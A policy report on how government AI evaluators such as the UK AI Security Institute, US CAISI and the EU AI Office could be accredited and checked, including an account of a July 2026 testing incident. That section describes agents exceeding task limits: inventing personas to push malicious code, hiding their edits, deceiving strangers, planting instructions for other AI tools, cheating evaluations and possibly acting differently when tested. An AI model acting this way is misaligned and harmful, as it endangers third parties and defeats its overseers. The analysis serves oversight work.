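# Accrediting and peer reviewing government AI testing bodies

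## What government AI testers do and how a testing body can be checked

State AI evaluators are government bodies that test AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to find out what they can do and what harm they could cause. Most of these bodies date from 2023 or later. Governments use their findings to brief ministers, warn developers about weaknesses before a model's release and, in the European Union, enforce the law. A laboratory that tests drinking water or blood samples normally answers to an outside body that has examined its staff and methods. Almost no such arrangements exist for AI evaluators, and they are hard to build because much of the work is secret and the methods are only a few years old.

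### The evaluators and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, justified a state body partly by arguing that tests related to national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use.

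AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers agreeing to share their models for testing before release. eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all shared their recent core models in this way, and that he did not rule out legislation. Two months later the arrangement temporarily broke down. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them, and that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, reported that AISI regained access after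 17 days.

AISI also cannot impose decisions on companies or governments once it has a result. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, noted this in an otherwise admiring commentary by a Google-sponsored fellow. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to a summary of its report in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

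The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It also depends on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 has since added a classified testing process. FedScoop reported in 2026 that CAISI had no formal authorisation from Congress. A House committee advanced a bill in June to authorise it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

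The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both tests and regulates AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Christoph (2026) describes its powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require remedies, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

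*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set the terms of access in July. The European Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also order the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

The Office has begun more gently than these powers allow. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Christoph warned in May that the responsible unit was small and that even fewer outside experts were able to assess the most advanced models. So although the Office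 has the strongest legal powers of any evaluator, it may not be the best able to test models.

These three bodies work with others through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the remaining members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Japan launched its institute in 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, while Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA.

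### One evaluation from question to report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes how staff would test, for example, whether a new model would help an inexperienced attacker break into a company's network. Details will have changed since, but the testing stages are still a usable guide.

The staff begin with a risk model, which describes the steps by which the AI model's help could lead to real damage, and derive tasks from it. A common task in cyber testing is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the AI system must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The choice of task can introduce error before testing starts, because a model may do well at puzzles and badly at real intrusions, or the reverse. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a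 low score in one area is weak evidence about performance in another.

AISI then asks for access to two versions of the model: the one the public will get and a "helpful only" one, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Time for testing is usually short. One option AISI considered was to do most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but how similar the two must be is an open scientific question. If testers measure the wrong version, their results will be wrong however careful they are, and a reader of the report could not tell.

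Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and other methods to bring out what a model can do. AISI staff adjust prompts and settings, give the model extra training, break its safeguards, and build software around it that lets it use tools or make repeated attempts. Mistakes are probably hardest to detect at this stage, because a failed task looks the same whether the model lacked the skill or the tester wrote a poor prompt. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score. AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for the two purposes.

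Next the testers run the tasks. Models respond differently to the same prompt from one attempt to the next, so the number of attempts matters. If an AI system finds the flag in one attempt out of five on average, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Testers could therefore report the same ability as "succeeds 20 per cent of the time" or as "can do it", and about one tester in nine who made ten attempts would see no success. Faulty software can also distort the results, since a crashed tool produces a failure unrelated to the model. The AI Security Institute reported that network members have agreed that evaluators should state their uncertainty and use quality checks such as reading transcripts (the records of what the model did).

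Grading is simple when the task is to find a flag. For open-ended answers, AISI has a second AI model do the grading using a marking scheme written by specialists, and calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. A grader that is too lenient or too harsh shifts all the scores in the same direction, so repeating the test will not reveal the bias.

To interpret a model's results, testers need to know how well people or other models do on the same tasks. Human scores depend on whether the subjects had internet access, how long they worked and whether they had a reason to try hard. A comparison with an older model can mislead if testers put less effort into eliciting that model's capabilities. Testers also have to decide when to stop. AISI described three tiers of testing, from automated runs that take a few days to expert probing over several weeks. Worrying or surprising results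 in one tier trigger the next. If the earlier tests miss a capability, testers may never run the later ones that might have found it.

AISI guards against some of this by writing its methods and a draft report before it receives the model, and by having research directors and external advisers review them. Testers can choose the final prompts and settings only once they have the model, so the advance plan does not cover these choices, on which elicitation most depends. AISI judged the science too immature for its evaluations to certify a system as safe.

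### Competence, safety and impartiality

Most of the errors above are failures of competence, meaning the ability to produce correct results. Checking competence means determining whether another skilled team, given the same model and question, would reach the same finding within the stated uncertainty.

A testing body can also be checked for safety, meaning whether its testing could cause harm. Evaluators run models without their usual safeguards and sometimes connect them to the internet. eWeek reported that in July 2026, AI agents under test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions that reached real people and systems outside the test. Theft or leaks could also cause harm, and AISI has acknowledged that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received. It restricts access by role, hires specialists to attack its own systems, and uses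 code names for developers and individual tests. An evaluator could have accurate results but poor containment, or the reverse, so a good report on one is weak evidence about the other.

Impartiality concerns whether funders, ministers or developers shape the findings, and there are reasons to ask this about both the UK and US testing bodies. AISI sits inside a ministry, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also serve as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI and asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) added that AISI would publish details of new international standards. In the United States,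 NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, and described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government. Both bodies also need the continued goodwill of the companies they test. None of this is evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but an outsider has no easy way to rule it out.

Under the EU rules, before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests, and the developer may object to the choice. These provisions cover only the appointed experts, while the Commission's ordinary rules apply to its own staff and political leadership.

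### The forms of checking

Other fields have developed several ways to check a testing body. Their names overlap in everyday speech, but they refer to different procedures, and each misses different problems.

| Form | What the checkers do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An independent body examines staff, equipment and methods, and formally finds an organisation competent to carry out specified tests (its scope of accreditation) | Untrained staff, untested methods, poor records | Errors in work outside the scope; an accepted method that measures the wrong thing |
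| Certification | An outside body attests that a product, person or management system meets a written standard | Departures from the standard | Wrong results from an organisation that follows the standard |
| Audit | Auditors compare records and conduct with rules or stated procedures | Skipped steps, undeclared interests, changes to a report without a stated reason | Faults in the rules; whatever staff did not record |
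| Proficiency test | Several laboratories measure the same or similar items, and an organiser judges each one against criteria set in advance | Wrong results, whatever their cause | The cause itself; careless work on days without a test |
| Peer review | Experts from bodies of the same kind examine the work | Poor judgement that no checklist covers | Assumptions the whole field shares; faults that colleagues prefer not to mention |

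For accreditation of laboratories the usual yardstick is ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.

The forms of checking differ in whether they would catch the weak elicitation in the network-intrusion example. An accreditor might find qualified staff and a documented procedure, and see nothing wrong. A proficiency test would show that this laboratory got less out of the model than others did, and a peer reviewer who read the transcripts might explain why. But a proficiency test needs a reference value, the agreed figure against which an organiser compares each result, and nobody knows the true figure for a new AI model. If every laboratory elicits badly, their results will agree and all be wrong. Even the best honest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

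To check a testing body's impartiality, an auditor could compare its draft report with the published one and ask who requested each change. A proficiency test would be almost no use for this, because a laboratory can measure a test item perfectly and still give in to a minister's pressure to soften its conclusions about a real model.

### Three kinds of secret

All these checks require access to the testing body's work. Network members agree in principle that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the results, but they list what to share as an open question. Evaluators keep three kinds of information secret, and the obstacles to sharing each kind differ.

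Dangerous test content includes working attack code, techniques for defeating a model's safeguards, and questions about making pathogens. Publishing it could help someone cause harm, and could also spoil the test, since developers might train later models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. A reviewer can sometimes use a surrogate task instead, which is harmless but requires the same testing skills. This shows whether the testing body's staff can measure well, but not whether the dangerous questions are good ones.

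Developers' confidential information includes unreleased models, model weights and internal results. A developer can consent to disclosure, and a contract or law can bind the person who sees the information. When the Commission moves towards fining a developer, its July 2026 regulation generally lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, provided they do not pass the contents to the company that engaged them. A similar arrangement could let a reviewer see an evaluator's records. Evaluators also keep information from developers. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and hopes to earn their trust without revealing its full methodology. This leaves the developer, which has the most technical knowledge of its model, poorly placed to check the evaluator's work on it.

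Classified material, such as intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon and what they lack, falls under state secrecy law, which neither the evaluator nor the developer can waive. A reviewer needs a security clearance and a reason to see the material, which rules out most academics and, without an agreement between governments, most foreign peers. An evaluation can contain all three kinds of material: a classified account of a threat, dangerous questions derived from it, and an unreleased model to answer them.

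### Who looks at these bodies today

Ministries set budgets and priorities and receive the findings, so they are not independent. Legislatures can question ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a February question about whether risk modelling for advanced AI was adequate, which the minister answered by describing AISI's purpose and its work with the national security community. Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office, can examine spending and management but do not normally repeat a laboratory's measurements. Developers discuss the tests with evaluators and know enough to dispute a result, but they also have an interest in doing so. Advisory boards and research institutes add informed opinion, usually without access to secret material. There is no technically skilled body, independent of both the ministry and the developers, that can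 see the tests, transcripts and unedited reports and say publicly whether the evaluator measures well, works safely and reports without interference. Recent proposals mostly concern private firms rather than the state evaluator. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommended accreditation as part of a market for evaluations, and a draft US bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have CAISI certify the private auditors of AI companies.

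## The UK AI Security Institute's testing incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI had a serious safety failure in its own testing. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, acted against people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI has published enough about the failure for a reasonable guess at what an outside check would have added.

### The test and the agents' conduct

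AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks, with one already in use. It tested seven models over 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents went beyond the test in 10 of those runs, taking a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

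Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The Mythos 5 rate, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave in a fresh test, because the actions were not separate events. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. That material could also have distorted the capability scores, since a score achieved with help from an earlier run does not measure what an agent can do alone.

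In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source software project. It invented several people to pressure a real maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to other people and tried to plant instructions for other AI tools to follow. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions but acknowledged that some had a limited effect outside the test. It said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

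AISI stressed that no model had escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates agents from AISI's other systems. But the agents could reach the public without escaping, because AISI had given them open internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full ability.

### From the alert to the restart

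On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code proposal. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

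AISI's one-hour response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have found out later, or from the people who received them.

Over the following days, staff searched all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert review of the transcripts. They told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI disclosed the incident publicly a week after the alert, publishing a summary and a technical report. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, commented the next day that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

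AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most evaluation activity after a first phase of security work. It had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, supported the work.

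AISI set the conditions for restarting and itself judged that it had met them. The NCSC brought expertise from outside AISI, but it is part of the same government and helped with the changes. Its involvement is therefore good evidence that AISI took competent advice, but much weaker evidence that the new arrangements would pass an independent inspection.

### Whether a reviewer would have caught the causes

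AISI defended its set-up partly by saying that its configuration choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations". The AI minister was more critical in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, concluding that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented AISI's incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

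Both accounts can be true, since AI evaluators may have shared a habit that security specialists already knew to be unsafe. If so, the result of an outside review would have depended heavily on the reviewer's profession. Another AI evaluator might have used a similar set-up and seen no problem with AISI's.

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so any reviewer who read the test plan would have known about it, but they might not have objected. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI wanted to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker. A fellow evaluator would probably have accepted this reasoning, but a security engineer would probably have asked why the agents needed unrestricted access to download tools. The engineer could also have pointed out that AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. One would expect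 the tightest controls in this evaluation, because it tested attack skills with the safety filters off.

An outsider would have been more likely to notice the lack of purpose-built monitoring in AISI's cyber evaluation than any of its other faults, because asking who watches a dangerous test while it runs and how they would stop it takes no knowledge of AI. AISI also had staff who understood monitoring well. On 23 July, two days before the incident began, it published lessons from its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

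The misconfigured tasks would have been much harder to spot. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. A reviewer who visited in the spring could not have seen an error in a prompt used in July, but could have asked whether someone always confirmed that a task could be solved by the intended route before agents attempted it. AISI has since added checks of this kind. Correct prompts would not have prevented all the misbehaviour, because in some of the runs where it occurred the agent had the instructions it needed.

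AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. A reviewer would have caught this only by asking when AISI made the decision and what would prompt a review. AISI's results show how quickly such a decision goes out of date. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a decision made a year earlier would have concerned models that could complete tasks only about a fifth as long (2.4 doublings, and 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3). The newest models were ahead of the trend. An annual inspection might therefore have approved the arrangement and been out of date by July. A rule that reopened the decision for each markedly stronger model would have been more likely to catch the problem.

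Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as their operators intend, needed such instructions. A reviewer might have suggested adding them, but they would have been a weak safeguard. Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their network access, limiting their permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It focuses on higher-risk tests, such as those in which agents have access to tools or networks, or the evaluator has reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. The guidance would have given a reviewer a good checklist, but it came out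 more than three months after the incident. The NCSC's practical advice on deploying AI agents securely also came too late, in August.

The remaining cause was the agent's persistence in pursuing its goal. AISI did not anticipate how far the agent would go, and an outsider probably would not have either, but there had been warnings. In April AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. On 21 July AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A reviewer who had read these posts would have had good reason to ask what a cheating agent could reach.

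All of this is easier to see afterwards, and involving a second organisation does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Its model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Although the partner's role was to build the tests and not to inspect them, having two organisations involved did not prevent the error.

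My best reading of the causes would be wrong to credit a general review with all of them.

A security specialist would probably have objected to the open internet access and the missing monitor, and fixing those two problems alone might have stopped most of the harm from reaching anyone. Catching the faulty prompts and the outdated risk decision required someone who was there more often than a visiting reviewer.

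### METR's intended review

When AISI disclosed the incident, it said it intended to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent third-party review. The two were still settling the scope. More than three months later, there was no public sign of a result. As of 17 November, AISI's list of posts included neither a review by METR nor an announcement of the review's terms, and Narayan did not mention METR in his September statement. The work may be going on in private.

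The value of such a review will depend largely on its terms. METR could examine only the 122 runs, or it could also examine AISI managers' decisions to allow open internet access. It would need the full transcripts, which contain attack methods and show how models behave in configurations not sold to the public. Both AISI and the developers would therefore have reasons to restrict what METR saw or published. If AISI could veto the findings, readers would learn little that they could not get from AISI itself.

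METR has the skills to read the transcripts, but it also runs evaluations itself and may share some of the field's habits. On 31 August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and it treated both events as near misses. Neither event disqualifies METR, but a security specialist working alongside it would make the review of AISI's containment more convincing.

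Anthropic has so far provided the closest thing to a second opinion. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation, which examined why Mythos 5 had ignored the limits of its task, and noted that Anthropic had carried out its own analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compared the two. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives false reassurance.

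A single investigator would have been less likely to reveal that disagreement. But Anthropic made the model and has an interest in how people explain its behaviour, just as AISI has an interest in how people judge the set-up. Anthropic also analysed the model's behaviour and did not inspect how AISI runs its tests.

### Scrutiny by government and Parliament

AISI changed departments around the time of the incident. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 6 August, but the government's page *AI Security Institute* now places it in the Cabinet Office. In a Cabinet Office statement, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had stopped the relevant activity, investigated and published the results, and was strengthening its security on NCSC advice. He announced no separate departmental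 inquiry into AISI.

Parliament's first questions were about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She did not ask about AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month.

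AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared before another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on 13 October. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that he shared the final panel with the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a director general from the business department. Former employees of AI companies and representatives of four developers had given evidence earlier that afternoon. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the developers' evidence covered how they work with AISI. At such a hearing, members of Parliament can make officials explain their decisions in public, but they are not in a position to inspect a test environment or read thousands of pages of transcripts.

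The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from its AI inquiry, on 18 November. The committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" and listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, insufficient controls on containment, and the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Its summary presents these mainly as gaps in what the state can require of developers. All three would apply equally to a state evaluator that runs the developers' most capable models with the safeguards off.

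Neither Narayan's statement nor the committee's summary mentions a National Audit Office examination of AISI, though there may have been one. Auditors would be well placed to examine the outdated risk decision, because they would not need to see any attack code to ask who approved internet access, when they approved it, and what was meant to trigger a fresh decision.

### How far self-reporting can go

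There is a good case that self-reporting worked. AISI detected the behaviour through its own procedures, contained it within an hour of the alert and told the public within a week. It gave figures that others could criticise, and admitted that it had failed to update its judgement of the risk. It then reported making the promised changes within two months. The committee found that the UK has no mandatory incident reporting, so AISI probably had little legal obligation to publish any of this. Other evaluators could learn from the account quickly, whereas a formal inquiry might have taken many months.

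But this incident was a fairly easy test of AISI's openness. The agents had left traces on a public website, where strangers had already challenged them, so AISI could not have counted on keeping the matter quiet. A failure that left no public trace, such as a leak of dangerous test questions or a badly elicited result, would be a much harder test of a system that relies on the evaluator to report itself.

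AISI also chose how to describe the incident, calling itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and writing that it had uncovered the behaviour in a controlled evaluation. An independent investigator might have hesitated to call the evaluation controlled, because the agents had been approaching strangers for three days without anyone at AISI noticing. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quoted AISI as saying that the incident "warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". AISI has been open about a good deal of what happened and has taken a good deal of action, but it has carried out most of the scrutiny itself.

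The weakest point is what may have happened before July. AISI said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. In a comparable search, Anthropic used a first scan to select 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by its model Claude, and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. In both searches, the organisation that might have missed something the first time decided what to look for and what counted as serious. An outside reviewer could test such a search with little effort by reading a random sample of old transcripts independently and comparing the results.

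## Classified model testing in the United States under Executive Order 14409

Outsiders can argue about AISI's July failure because AISI published the details. In the United States, President Trump had already made an important part of AI testing classified, so a similar mistake there might never become public.

### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term any further, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify.

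Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no wait before public release, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* described the 30 days as a period before publication. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

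The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) write the benchmark. The NSA is the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, and CISA defends civilian networks. The three agencies must consult NIST and several White House officials on the benchmark. The NSA director then makes the determination after consulting CISA, other defence officials and two White House advisers, but has no duty to consult NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

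Read literally, the order has the director determine only the threshold. Commentators generally assume that the director also decides whether each model meets it, and the order assigns that decision to nobody else. The order also does not name the agency whose staff run the tests.

Developers cannot refuse the label, although they can refuse access. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies it through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers may not learn their scores either. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described a benchmark that companies may use to assess their own models, but the order itself commits agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate" and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

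The rules for access are also secret. A White House official said the framework was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

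It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice, since a developer thinking of declining would have two earlier government interventions in mind. In June, before the framework was finished, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

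### The NSA as author and judge

In October the policy researcher Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider with technical expertise is in a position to catch errors. Treasury and CISA help to write the benchmark, but neither can overrule the director, and both would be reviewing a test they had helped to design.

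Errors that wrongly place a model below the threshold would be especially hard to find. If testers prompt a model badly and it scores too low, for example, it does not receive the label. The government then has no claim to the 30 days of access in which someone might have noticed the mistake.

Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are research organisations, run by universities or nonprofits, that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Liu named four candidates: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decisions. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves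 cloud services, divides the work in a similar way. Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The proposal is practical because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on developers' money. A second team of testers could well catch the kind of poor prompting described above.

The proposal is less convincing as a check on the NSA. The Defense Department would choose the assessors and already sponsors the centres, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre works for the NSA itself. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. That is reasonable if their job is to test models, but a centre would find it awkward to tell its main customer that the benchmark was wrong. The proposal would be stronger if assessors could also report disagreements directly to Congress. The benchmark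 would also remain classified, whereas cloud companies in FedRAMP can read and dispute the security requirements.

The NSA has some experience of being assessed by outsiders. It runs the US scheme for certifying secure products under the Common Criteria, an international arrangement whose members assess one another.

### Secrecy and existing oversight

Trump gave no specific reason in the order for classifying the benchmark, beyond saying that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, gives the most obvious reason: an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy would also make it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

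These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide how many attempts a model gets, how testers estimate their uncertainty, or who reviewed the threshold. An agency could publish those last three details without revealing any attacks.

Hickok also objected that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress, gives no role to Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and leaves the public no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This describes the order fairly, but agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so the general rules on oversight still apply.

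The NSA has its own inspector general, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The inspector general can examine the NSA's part in classified model testing, and the inspectors general of the Treasury and Homeland Security can examine their departments' parts. The Defense Secretary can cite national security to stop some inquiries by the Defense Department's inspector general, but Congress must be told.

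The House and Senate intelligence committees are entitled to information about intelligence activities, but testing an American company's chatbot may not count as one. They still have a say over the NSA's budget, as do the armed services committees. The GAO has staff with security clearances and can investigate at a committee's request, but agencies can withhold some intelligence records from it. Freedom of information law covers the NSA, but its exemption for properly classified material would probably defeat most requests about the benchmark.

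So official oversight can cover this process, at least in principle. It is best suited to checking whether officials followed the law, spent money properly and kept adequate records. An inspector general could hire specialists to rerun a sample of tests, but the order does not require this.

The order also does not address the kind of failure AISI had. It requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against disloyal insiders when the government handles a developer's model, but it has no provision on keeping an agent under test from reaching strangers. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

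### CAISI's reports after June

Within days of the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

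In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was too sweeping in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of publications includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both from July, and an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It also includes guidance on handling incidents during testing and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

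The list includes no report devoted to an American model published since the order. The order may not be the main reason, because such reports had already become rare. The clearest example on the list is a joint pre-release test with AISI from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Reports on Chinese models still include American models as comparisons. In July, well after the reported ban, CAISI published cyber scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off.

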